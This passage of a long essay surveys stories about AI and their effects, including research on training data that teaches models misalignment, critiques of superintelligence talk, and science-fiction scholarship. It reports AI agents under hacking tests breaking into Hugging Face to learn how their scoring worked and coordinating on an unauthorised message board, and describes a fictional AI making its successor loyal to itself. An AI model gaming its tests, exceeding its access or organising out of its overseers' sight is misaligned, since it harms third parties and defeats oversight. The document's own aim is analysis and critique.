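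The AI Futures Project had also anticipated this. It argued that if bad stories could make a model bad, good stories should be able to make one good, and that anyone who believed in the effect ought to be writing them. This seems to be roughly why Alexander supported the 5,000 novels.

The post also expresses hope that nobody will ever have to depend on such an effect. It compares a superintelligence whose values came from stray details in its reading to a self-driving car whose destination depended on all human text, and argues that asking people not to write about Death Valley would be a poor way to make that car safe.

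### Warning readers without teaching models

A good warning story shows in detail how a disaster could happen. Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable may convince a reader that a program could hurt people, but a model trained on it may learn that AIs hurt people when they can.

Writers could stay quiet, but readers would lose a benefit for the sake of avoiding a very small effect on models. Asking for silence could also become an excuse for ignoring writers. One commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* feared that people would use the idea as a "rhetorical cudgel" against those who warn about AI. Another thought that site owners should do what they can to keep such discussions away from the programs that collect training text, though no method is foolproof. Reviews and summaries elsewhere would still repeat the plot of a popular book.

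Developers can instead filter the text out of the training data, which leaves everyone else free to read and write it. But filters are crude, and the blocklist that Tice and colleagues used removed a news report about a public meeting on the ethics of military AI. Filtering also keeps a model from learning what deception by an AI looks like, which it would need to know to help people detect it. When the training data included text about well-behaved AIs throughout, filtering had no clear benefit after post-training, since the misalignment rate was 16 per cent with the filter and 13 per cent without it. Tice and colleagues would still consider removing certain details, such as how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

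Conditional pretraining, one of the remedies Turner proposed, keeps the text but labels it. Developers put one tag before documents with good behaviour and another before those with bad behaviour, and the model learns both patterns and which tag goes with each. When people use the model, the developer supplies the good tag. The model has still learned the bad behaviour, though, and somebody who found the other tag might be able to bring it out.

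Adding counterexamples is the approach with the best evidence so far. It also gives whoever chooses the examples some influence over a model's values. People who care about animals could add stories in which an AI protects non-human beings, but Tice and colleagues acknowledge that bad actors could use the method too.

This could work without writers softening their warnings. In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 sets out to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company. Tice and colleagues used that passage for their question about designing a successor, and then generated documents in which another AI faces the same choice, considers what Agent-4 did and decides against it.

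## Who supplies the stories, and whom they serve

A developer who chooses the stories in a model's training data gains some influence over the model. Companies, governments and investors have a similar influence over people, because they pay for many of the stories about superintelligence and repeat the ones that suit them. Critics from literary studies, art and political science worry more about whose interests a story serves than about how an individual reader misjudges it.

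### Blaming the machine

In the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, robots are called "mecha" (mechanical) and living beings "orga" (organic). Heffernan (2024), in *Orga is not Mecha*, argues that people in the AI industry confuse the two when they warn that superintelligent machines could end humanity. She calls this fear a psychological displacement. In her account, the industry uses vast resources and damages the environment and society, but its members cannot acknowledge their responsibility, so they unconsciously put an autonomous machine in the industry's place.

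Her main example is Stanley Kubrick, who consulted computer scientists for *2001* and at first accepted their vision of intelligent, immortal machines. The film then shaped AI research. By the 1980s, when he was working on *A.I.*, the field was entering a slump and environmental concerns had weakened faith in progress. He consulted scientists again, but this time he planned a dark fairy tale about a corporation that keeps trying to turn mecha into orga in spite of a climate crisis. (Steven Spielberg made the film after Kubrick's death.)

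In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) accepts that science fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments, but argues that it cannot supply valid foresight because its makers tailor it to a popular audience. He also thinks it draws young people into the industry, since those who enjoy stories about fantastic machines may grow up wanting to build them. His most useful objection is that books about controlling AI, such as Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, treat human interests as if everybody shared them. A machine that looked after "human interests" in a city, for example, would have to decide between landlords and tenants when their interests conflict.

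Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Speculative, human-like pictures of AI were common, and some papers defined the dangerous machine by its consciousness. Few discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. This is some evidence of a gap in the academic debate, but the search ended in September 2024 and excluded the books and blogs that, as Bareis and colleagues note, dominate the debate. Papers on one subject also often leave out others, so the gap doesn't show that papers on existential risk draw attention away from these topics.

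Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim more directly in experiments that showed people headlines about catastrophic AI. The headlines did not make people less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured public worry, though, and concern about catastrophe may still draw research money or legislators' time away from other problems.

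Heffernan's psychological claim is hard to test, and even if correct, it does not settle whether the machines are dangerous. A thief may fear burglars because she feels guilty about her own thefts, and a burglar may still break into her house. Yudkowsky objects as strongly as Heffernan does to treating fiction as evidence, yet he considers superintelligence extremely dangerous.

Grba argues that software built to pursue a fixed goal has no reason to come up with domination as its ultimate purpose. The usual argument that such software could be dangerous does not require this, because access and resources are useful for almost any goal. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's investigation, published in August, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly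 at finding out how the test's scoring program worked.

Those agents broke in without anyone having to give them a wish to rule. Whatever stories they had learned from, the break-in is documented and had a real victim. The agents were not superintelligent, so it does not show what a superintelligence would do. But it was both a present harm and a loss of control, so people need not choose which of these to worry about. Grba himself finds it plausible that engineers may irreversibly hand critical tasks to powerful systems that they cannot properly control. He complains that Russell overlooks how recklessly companies already do this with flawed systems.

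### Builders who warn about what they build

O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, regards warnings about superintelligence as a way of gaining power. His essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* appeared in the magazine Noema in December 2025. Sam Altman and Elon Musk warn of catastrophe while racing to build the machines that might cause it. This makes them look like reluctant guardians of humanity, who can ask for enormous investment, little regulation and the right to decide alone. O'Sullivan argues that predicting human-level AI in five to twenty years also helps them, because the date is close enough to attract investment now but too distant for anyone to be held to account.

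Meanwhile, AI already manages people. In Amazon's warehouses, handheld devices calculate workers' routes and track their pace. Hundreds of thousands of moderators, mostly in poorer countries, look at violent and abusive material so that programs can learn to filter it. Ted Chiang made a similar contrast in an interview described in Gamereactor's *Science fiction-forfatteren Ted Chiang har allerede avvist den romantiserte forestillingen*. The question in science fiction used to be whether people should let a machine make their decisions, which he considers philosophically interesting. The question today is whether they should let Amazon make them, and he thinks the answer is plainly no.

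O'Sullivan's strongest example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board, which had a duty to restrain the chief executive, Altman, tried to dismiss him over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while the board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that talk of saving humanity gives way when it conflicts with profit.

He may be right about the executives, but that wouldn't show how dangerous superintelligence is. If their warnings attract investors whether or not it is dangerous, they are as poor evidence as films about robot revolts. But Turing and Good raised the problem of control before there was an industry to profit from it, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known people warning of it now, is a university researcher.

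The same story can also cost companies money when legislators believe it. Bareis and colleagues describe SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. It would have required safety tests and made large developers legally liable. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Observers can also learn more from an act that costs a company money than from a speech. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* noted that OpenAI cancelled the launch of a new model in September 2026 over safety concerns. Cynics could see the cancellation as publicity too, although it would be an expensive way to get it.

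O'Sullivan concedes that theorists of superintelligence clarified questions of control and long-term risk that later helped policymakers. Some of his remedies would appeal to them. He wants governments to be able to require developers to demonstrate safety before releasing a system, and to agree on limits to the most dangerous research. He also wants workers to have a say over the software that manages them, and citizens' assemblies to decide whether a city may use facial recognition. People could support all these measures without agreeing on whether a superintelligence is coming.

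The White House has since given him a simpler example of language at work. Its executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Trump signed on 29 September, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in their letters, reports and websites, according to the text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Under the definition that Business Today quotes, the new term means whatever an existing statute calls artificial intelligence, including machine-based systems that make predictions or recommendations to meet goals set by people.

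The order's definition of "super intelligence" would probably cover a program that recommends films, so American government documents now also apply Bostrom's word for an intellect far beyond ours to software with very limited abilities. Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve the technology's image, and cites a poll in which 73 per cent of respondents would oppose a new data centre in their community. If so, the order is meant to encourage hope, whereas O'Sullivan is mostly concerned with the uses of fear. The definition may not last, because the president's science adviser has 60 days to draft a legal one, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

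### A technology like markets and offices

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi think science fiction has led people to expect the wrong kind of thing. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they trace the debate to Vernor Vinge in the 1990s and call it a scandal that his dream still shapes discussion of language models, which came twenty years later. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues had already called the picture of such models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived" in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They see a model as more like a library or a market. It connects its user with the many people who wrote its training text, much as a market connects a shopper with farmers she will never meet.

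Markets and bureaucracies rely on summaries, such as prices and census categories, that leave out most of the detail. Farrell and Shalizi call these summaries coarse-grainings. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators, where farmers sold their crops, found that they could mix a poor batch with just enough good grain to reach a better grade. Farmers felt robbed but found it hard to organise against rules that looked purely technical.

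A language model summarizes an enormous body of text, so one can ask what it leaves out and who benefits. Training rewards good performance on average, at the expense of rare cases. A model may therefore serve people badly if little of its training text is by or about people like them, and its output may give no sign of this.

Farrell and Shalizi also give an example of what the wrong picture can lead to. One of them asked a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the American civil service, whether dismissing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it would not matter, because human-level AI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to get rid of most of those jobs anyway. This is a single anecdote about an unnamed person, but it shows how somebody can act on a forecast before anyone can check it. Farrell and Shalizi argue that even a very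 capable machine could not simply take over such work, because officials have to choose between goals with no common measure. For instance, during the Depression the Work Projects Administration had to weigh reviving the economy against helping the unemployed immediately. A machine could pick one of these goals, but it would be making a political decision.

In their paper, Farrell and Shalizi complain mainly about speculative non-fiction. They say that novelists usually take more care with complexity and seldom pose as prophets. They also find the stories about all-powerful machines not weird enough.

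But a social technology can also act. A company is an arrangement between people, with no mind of its own, but it can buy a rival or poison a river. The comparison with a library suits a model that answers questions better than one that developers have connected to tools and left to work for hours. The Hugging Face intruders exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. Someone investigating that incident needs to know what the agents were trying to achieve, which the library comparison gives no reason to ask, and how they organised themselves, which is a question for a social scientist.

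### Sympathy for the weapon

Walton's 2024 article *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* begins with a parable. In it, massacres take place every day near your home, and you discover a popular genre whose storytellers ask you to empathise with the murderers' weapons. They say the stories also hold serious lessons, since "we" might one day lose control of the weapons. Their "we" includes both the people who wield the weapons and the people killed by them.

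Walton's comparison extends beyond military AI to an industry that deepens inequality, consumes energy and minerals, and helps companies and states watch people, while much science fiction is still about whether a robot can love. These harms have no good equivalent in a story about a person. If a biased program refuses loans to one neighbourhood, there is no rebellion or individual villain to describe. Walton therefore asks whether science fiction is an especially bad way to think about machine learning, the statistical method behind most current AI.

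Peter Watts's story "Malak" shows how strong the pull towards empathy is. Its main character, Azrael, is an autonomous weapon that turns on its own commanders. Watts insists that Azrael feels nothing and has no self-awareness, but his wording keeps suggesting otherwise. He describes it as hesitating and uncertain, and even the word "remorseless" brings to mind the remorse it lacks.

Empathy is only part of the complaint. In "The Big Four vs. ORWELL", by Jeff Hewitt, a language model contains the complete text of every work it has been given. Real models generally do not store their training texts like this, but many readers think they do. The invented world differs from the real one exactly where readers are already mistaken, so a novum like this confirms the mistake and produces no estrangement.

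Walton calls the general condition DARK, short for Disinformative Anticipatory-Residual Knowledge. The genre's ideas about the field are appealing but out of date, and people still use them to correct those who have kept up. Twentieth-century novels do still contain valuable knowledge about the past.

However, Walton also discusses stories that do illuminate machine learning, and says that they succeed largely despite the genre. This is difficult to check, because if every good story counts as an exception, no number of good stories could count against the claim. A fair test would compare science fiction with another genre, such as crime novels, which Walton does not do. The article also dates from when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. Developers have since built agents that act for hours without supervision, and the genre's old question about machines that exceed their orders has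 become practical again.

The parable also assumes its conclusion about machines. A knife has no inner life, but people disagree about whether an artificial mind could have one, and *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* would be a much worse story if Chiang had ruled that out. Sympathy for a machine does harm when it crowds out sympathy for the people the machine affects, and an author can avoid this by putting those people in the story. Walton acknowledges that some of the readings may be unfair and that the genre could change quickly.

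### Four hopes and the fears that go with them

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who studied AI narratives together at Cambridge, have worked out what the familiar stories offer people. In "Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality" (2019), they surveyed about 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identified four pairs of hopes and fears.

| Hope | What people want | Fear | What could go wrong |
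|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | A much longer life | Inhumanity | Losing one's identity in the process |
| Ease | A life free of work | Obsolescence | Becoming unnecessary |
| Gratification | Having one's desires fulfilled | Alienation | People no longer needing one another |
| Dominance | Power over others | Uprising | The machines turning on their owners |

Each hope turns into the matching fear when people lose control. Only the last pair resembles *The Terminator*. The hope in that pair is uncomfortable because dominance requires someone to be dominated, so a story that promises "us" power through AI leaves some people out of "us".

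With Kate Coughlan, Cave and Dihal then surveyed a representative sample of the British public about the eight ideas. Only ease (AI making life easier) and immortality (AI extending life) produced more excitement than concern. Many respondents felt they had no influence over how AI develops, and some of them already blamed the power of companies or governments.

In "Expert Views about Missing Narratives", Jennifer Chubb, Darren Reed and Peter Cowling interviewed leading scholars about the stories nobody tells about AI. The experts described a debate split between threats and short-sighted technical solutions, and named technology companies, the popular media and science-fiction writers as the main storytellers. They said there were too few accounts of what AI can do now and how people live with it day to day. One spoke of a "story crisis". Chubb, Reed and Cowling call for more varied storytellers,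 but also say people should listen to stories that already exist.

That addition matters because interviews record only the stories experts have noticed. Walton names 14 stories from the previous decade about life under algorithms and platforms. In one, Stephen Oram's "Poisoning Prejudice", a resident keeps uploading pictures of petty crime so that the police's system will send more officers to the area. The experts wanted everyday accounts like this one, but it has far fewer readers than *The Terminator* has viewers. A publisher or a film studio could do more than another novelist to bring such stories to a larger audience.

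### Gods, neighbours and being late

Stories from other countries can also widen the range. *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection edited by Cave and Dihal, covers how different cultures picture intelligent machines and includes work on recent Chinese science fiction. According to a summary on the Russian site 72news.ru, the American writer Annalee Newitz discussed the contrast between China and the West with the Chinese novelist Chen Qiufan in New Scientist in October 2026.

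Newitz argues that superintelligence, as Bostrom popularised it, repeats a Christian picture of the world, in which an all-powerful God rules through a class of priests. Pessimists and enthusiasts argue like rival sects over what God intends. Chen replies that Chinese tradition has no single almighty God. Its deities are more like powerful neighbours with official duties, so people tend to imagine AI as a tool, a bureaucrat, a helper or a relative. He says their deepest fear is of missing the next industrial revolution, whereas Americans ask who will save or condemn them.

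The bureaucrat is a useful picture because people usually ask what an official's office allows her to do and where to complain about her, not whether she will save the world. Farrell and Shalizi would recognise these questions.

This contrast oversimplifies both civilisations. Westerners also worry about being late. Good claimed in the 1960s that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and O'Sullivan lists the fear of losing a race to China among the American industry's main arguments. Not all Chinese writers think of AI as a neighbour, either. In an interview reported in Global Times' *AI points to the future of Earth’s civilization*, Liu Cixin, the author of *The Three-Body Problem*, said that AI points to a future for Earth's civilisation that "may not belong to humans" but is still meaningful. He compared AI to aliens and said that people's first question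 would be survival if AI surpassed them while they stayed as they are. He also thought the idea of a sudden takeover might be oversimplified.

Foreign readers hear about Chinese science fiction from only a few people, often Chen. At a gathering in New York, he called the choice between hope and doom overly simplistic, according to American Community Media's *China’s Science Fiction Writers Navigate the Widening US-China Divide*. Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions Report* describes a seminar on four decades of Chinese AI fiction in which he also took part. Chen is a thoughtful novelist who can speak well about his own work, but his views can't be taken as representative of 1.4 billion people.

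### Who pays for hope

Chen wrote his best-known work on AI, *AI 2041* (2021), with Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former president of Google China who has money at stake in AI. Each of Chen's ten stories is followed by an essay by Lee. Walton finds that these essays play down or distract from whatever critical thoughts the stories provoke. Hernandez, in *The Digital Age of Enlightenment*, says the book is more promotion of AI than real inquiry. He also notes that Chen had earlier written "State of Trance" with a model that Lee developed and trained on Chen's writing. The story won a Chinese literary competition in 2019, ahead of the Nobel laureate Mo Yan.

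A writer's motives do not disprove a hopeful claim any more than they disprove a warning. Lee's investments give readers a reason to check his claims against other sources, but the claims may still be true. Fiction backed by a company is also not always advertising. Microsoft co-published the collection in which Nancy Kress's "Machine Learning" first appeared, and that story is one of the few that Walton praises for using real concepts from the field.

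The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, paid for hopeful futures in another way, by running a worldbuilding contest in 2022 with cash prizes for entries set in 2045. Entrants had to supply a timeline, short stories and answers to practical questions about their world. Under the rules, human-level AI had existed for at least five years, there had been no major war, and the world was not a dystopia. The institute does not sell AI, and in 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. However, Bareis and colleagues note that Musk, who runs an AI company, is one of its external advisers.

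The rules probably influenced the entries more than any donor did. Someone who thought the best future for 2045 was one without human-level AI could not enter the contest. Requiring a happy ending also prevents writers from following a premise honestly to a bad outcome. The Future Vision XPRIZE, a competition for hopeful films about the future, likewise sets the tone in advance. But stories about destructive AI are plentiful, and a prize can encourage writers to attempt something that film studios seldom buy. The organisers could keep that benefit by rewarding detail instead of cheerfulness, and by asking every entrant to say who owns the machines, who can overrule them and who is worse off than before.

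### A partner with an owner

Those questions are particularly awkward for the idea of symbiosis, which Banerjee proposed as a replacement for the usual stories. Over five years of working together, an AI assistant might learn how a woman writes, and she might learn which tasks to leave to it. They would look like partners, but a company owns the assistant and keeps the records of their conversations. It can double the price, change the assistant's behaviour overnight or discontinue it. A story about only the woman and the assistant leaves out the company, which has the most power of the three.

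Weyl's picture of superintelligence as a collective of people and machines needs the same check. He works for Microsoft, which has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to O'Sullivan, and built OpenAI's models into many products. A company that sells AI to offices stands to benefit if people believe AI works best as part of human institutions. That view may still be correct, and Weyl gives reasons for it that readers can examine. It also matters who would control the connections between the people and the machines.

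Wild and Wachsmann (2026) take symbiosis more literally in *Symbiotic Intelligence*, an arts project that builds installations with living mycelium, the network of fine threads from which mushrooms grow. They object that Western stories about AI treat intelligence as a contest between individuals, in which the cleverer species replaces the weaker one. Mycelium suggests a different picture because it has no leader and lives by exchange with other organisms.

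Their first installation, *Interference Spores*, opened in a London gallery in June 2023. Sensors detected tiny voltage changes in grey oyster mycelium, and each spike dimmed eight red lights and set off a jammer that disrupted the gallery's wireless network. Wild and Wachsmann deliberately left the purpose of the jamming unclear. People who lost their connection could not tell whether the fungus was greeting the internet or attacking it, much as the scientists in *Solaris* cannot interpret their visitors.

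Wild and Wachsmann want to change what people find imaginable. They do not treat the electrical signals as evidence that fungi think, or claim any direct influence on how engineers build AI. They also hold workshops for people the debate usually overlooks, partly meeting a request by Chubb, Reed and Cowling. But they do not record the workshops as data, so nobody can say whether the participants' ideas changed.

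The installation counters the assumption that intelligence must belong to a single competitor. It is less useful for thinking about power, because symbiosis in a gallery is also unequal. The artists choose the sensors, keep the mycelium moist and decide when the exhibition closes. Wild and Wachsmann accept that this gives them duties of care towards the fungus. A company that owned one half of a partnership between people and machines would also have duties, and its customers would need some way to enforce them.
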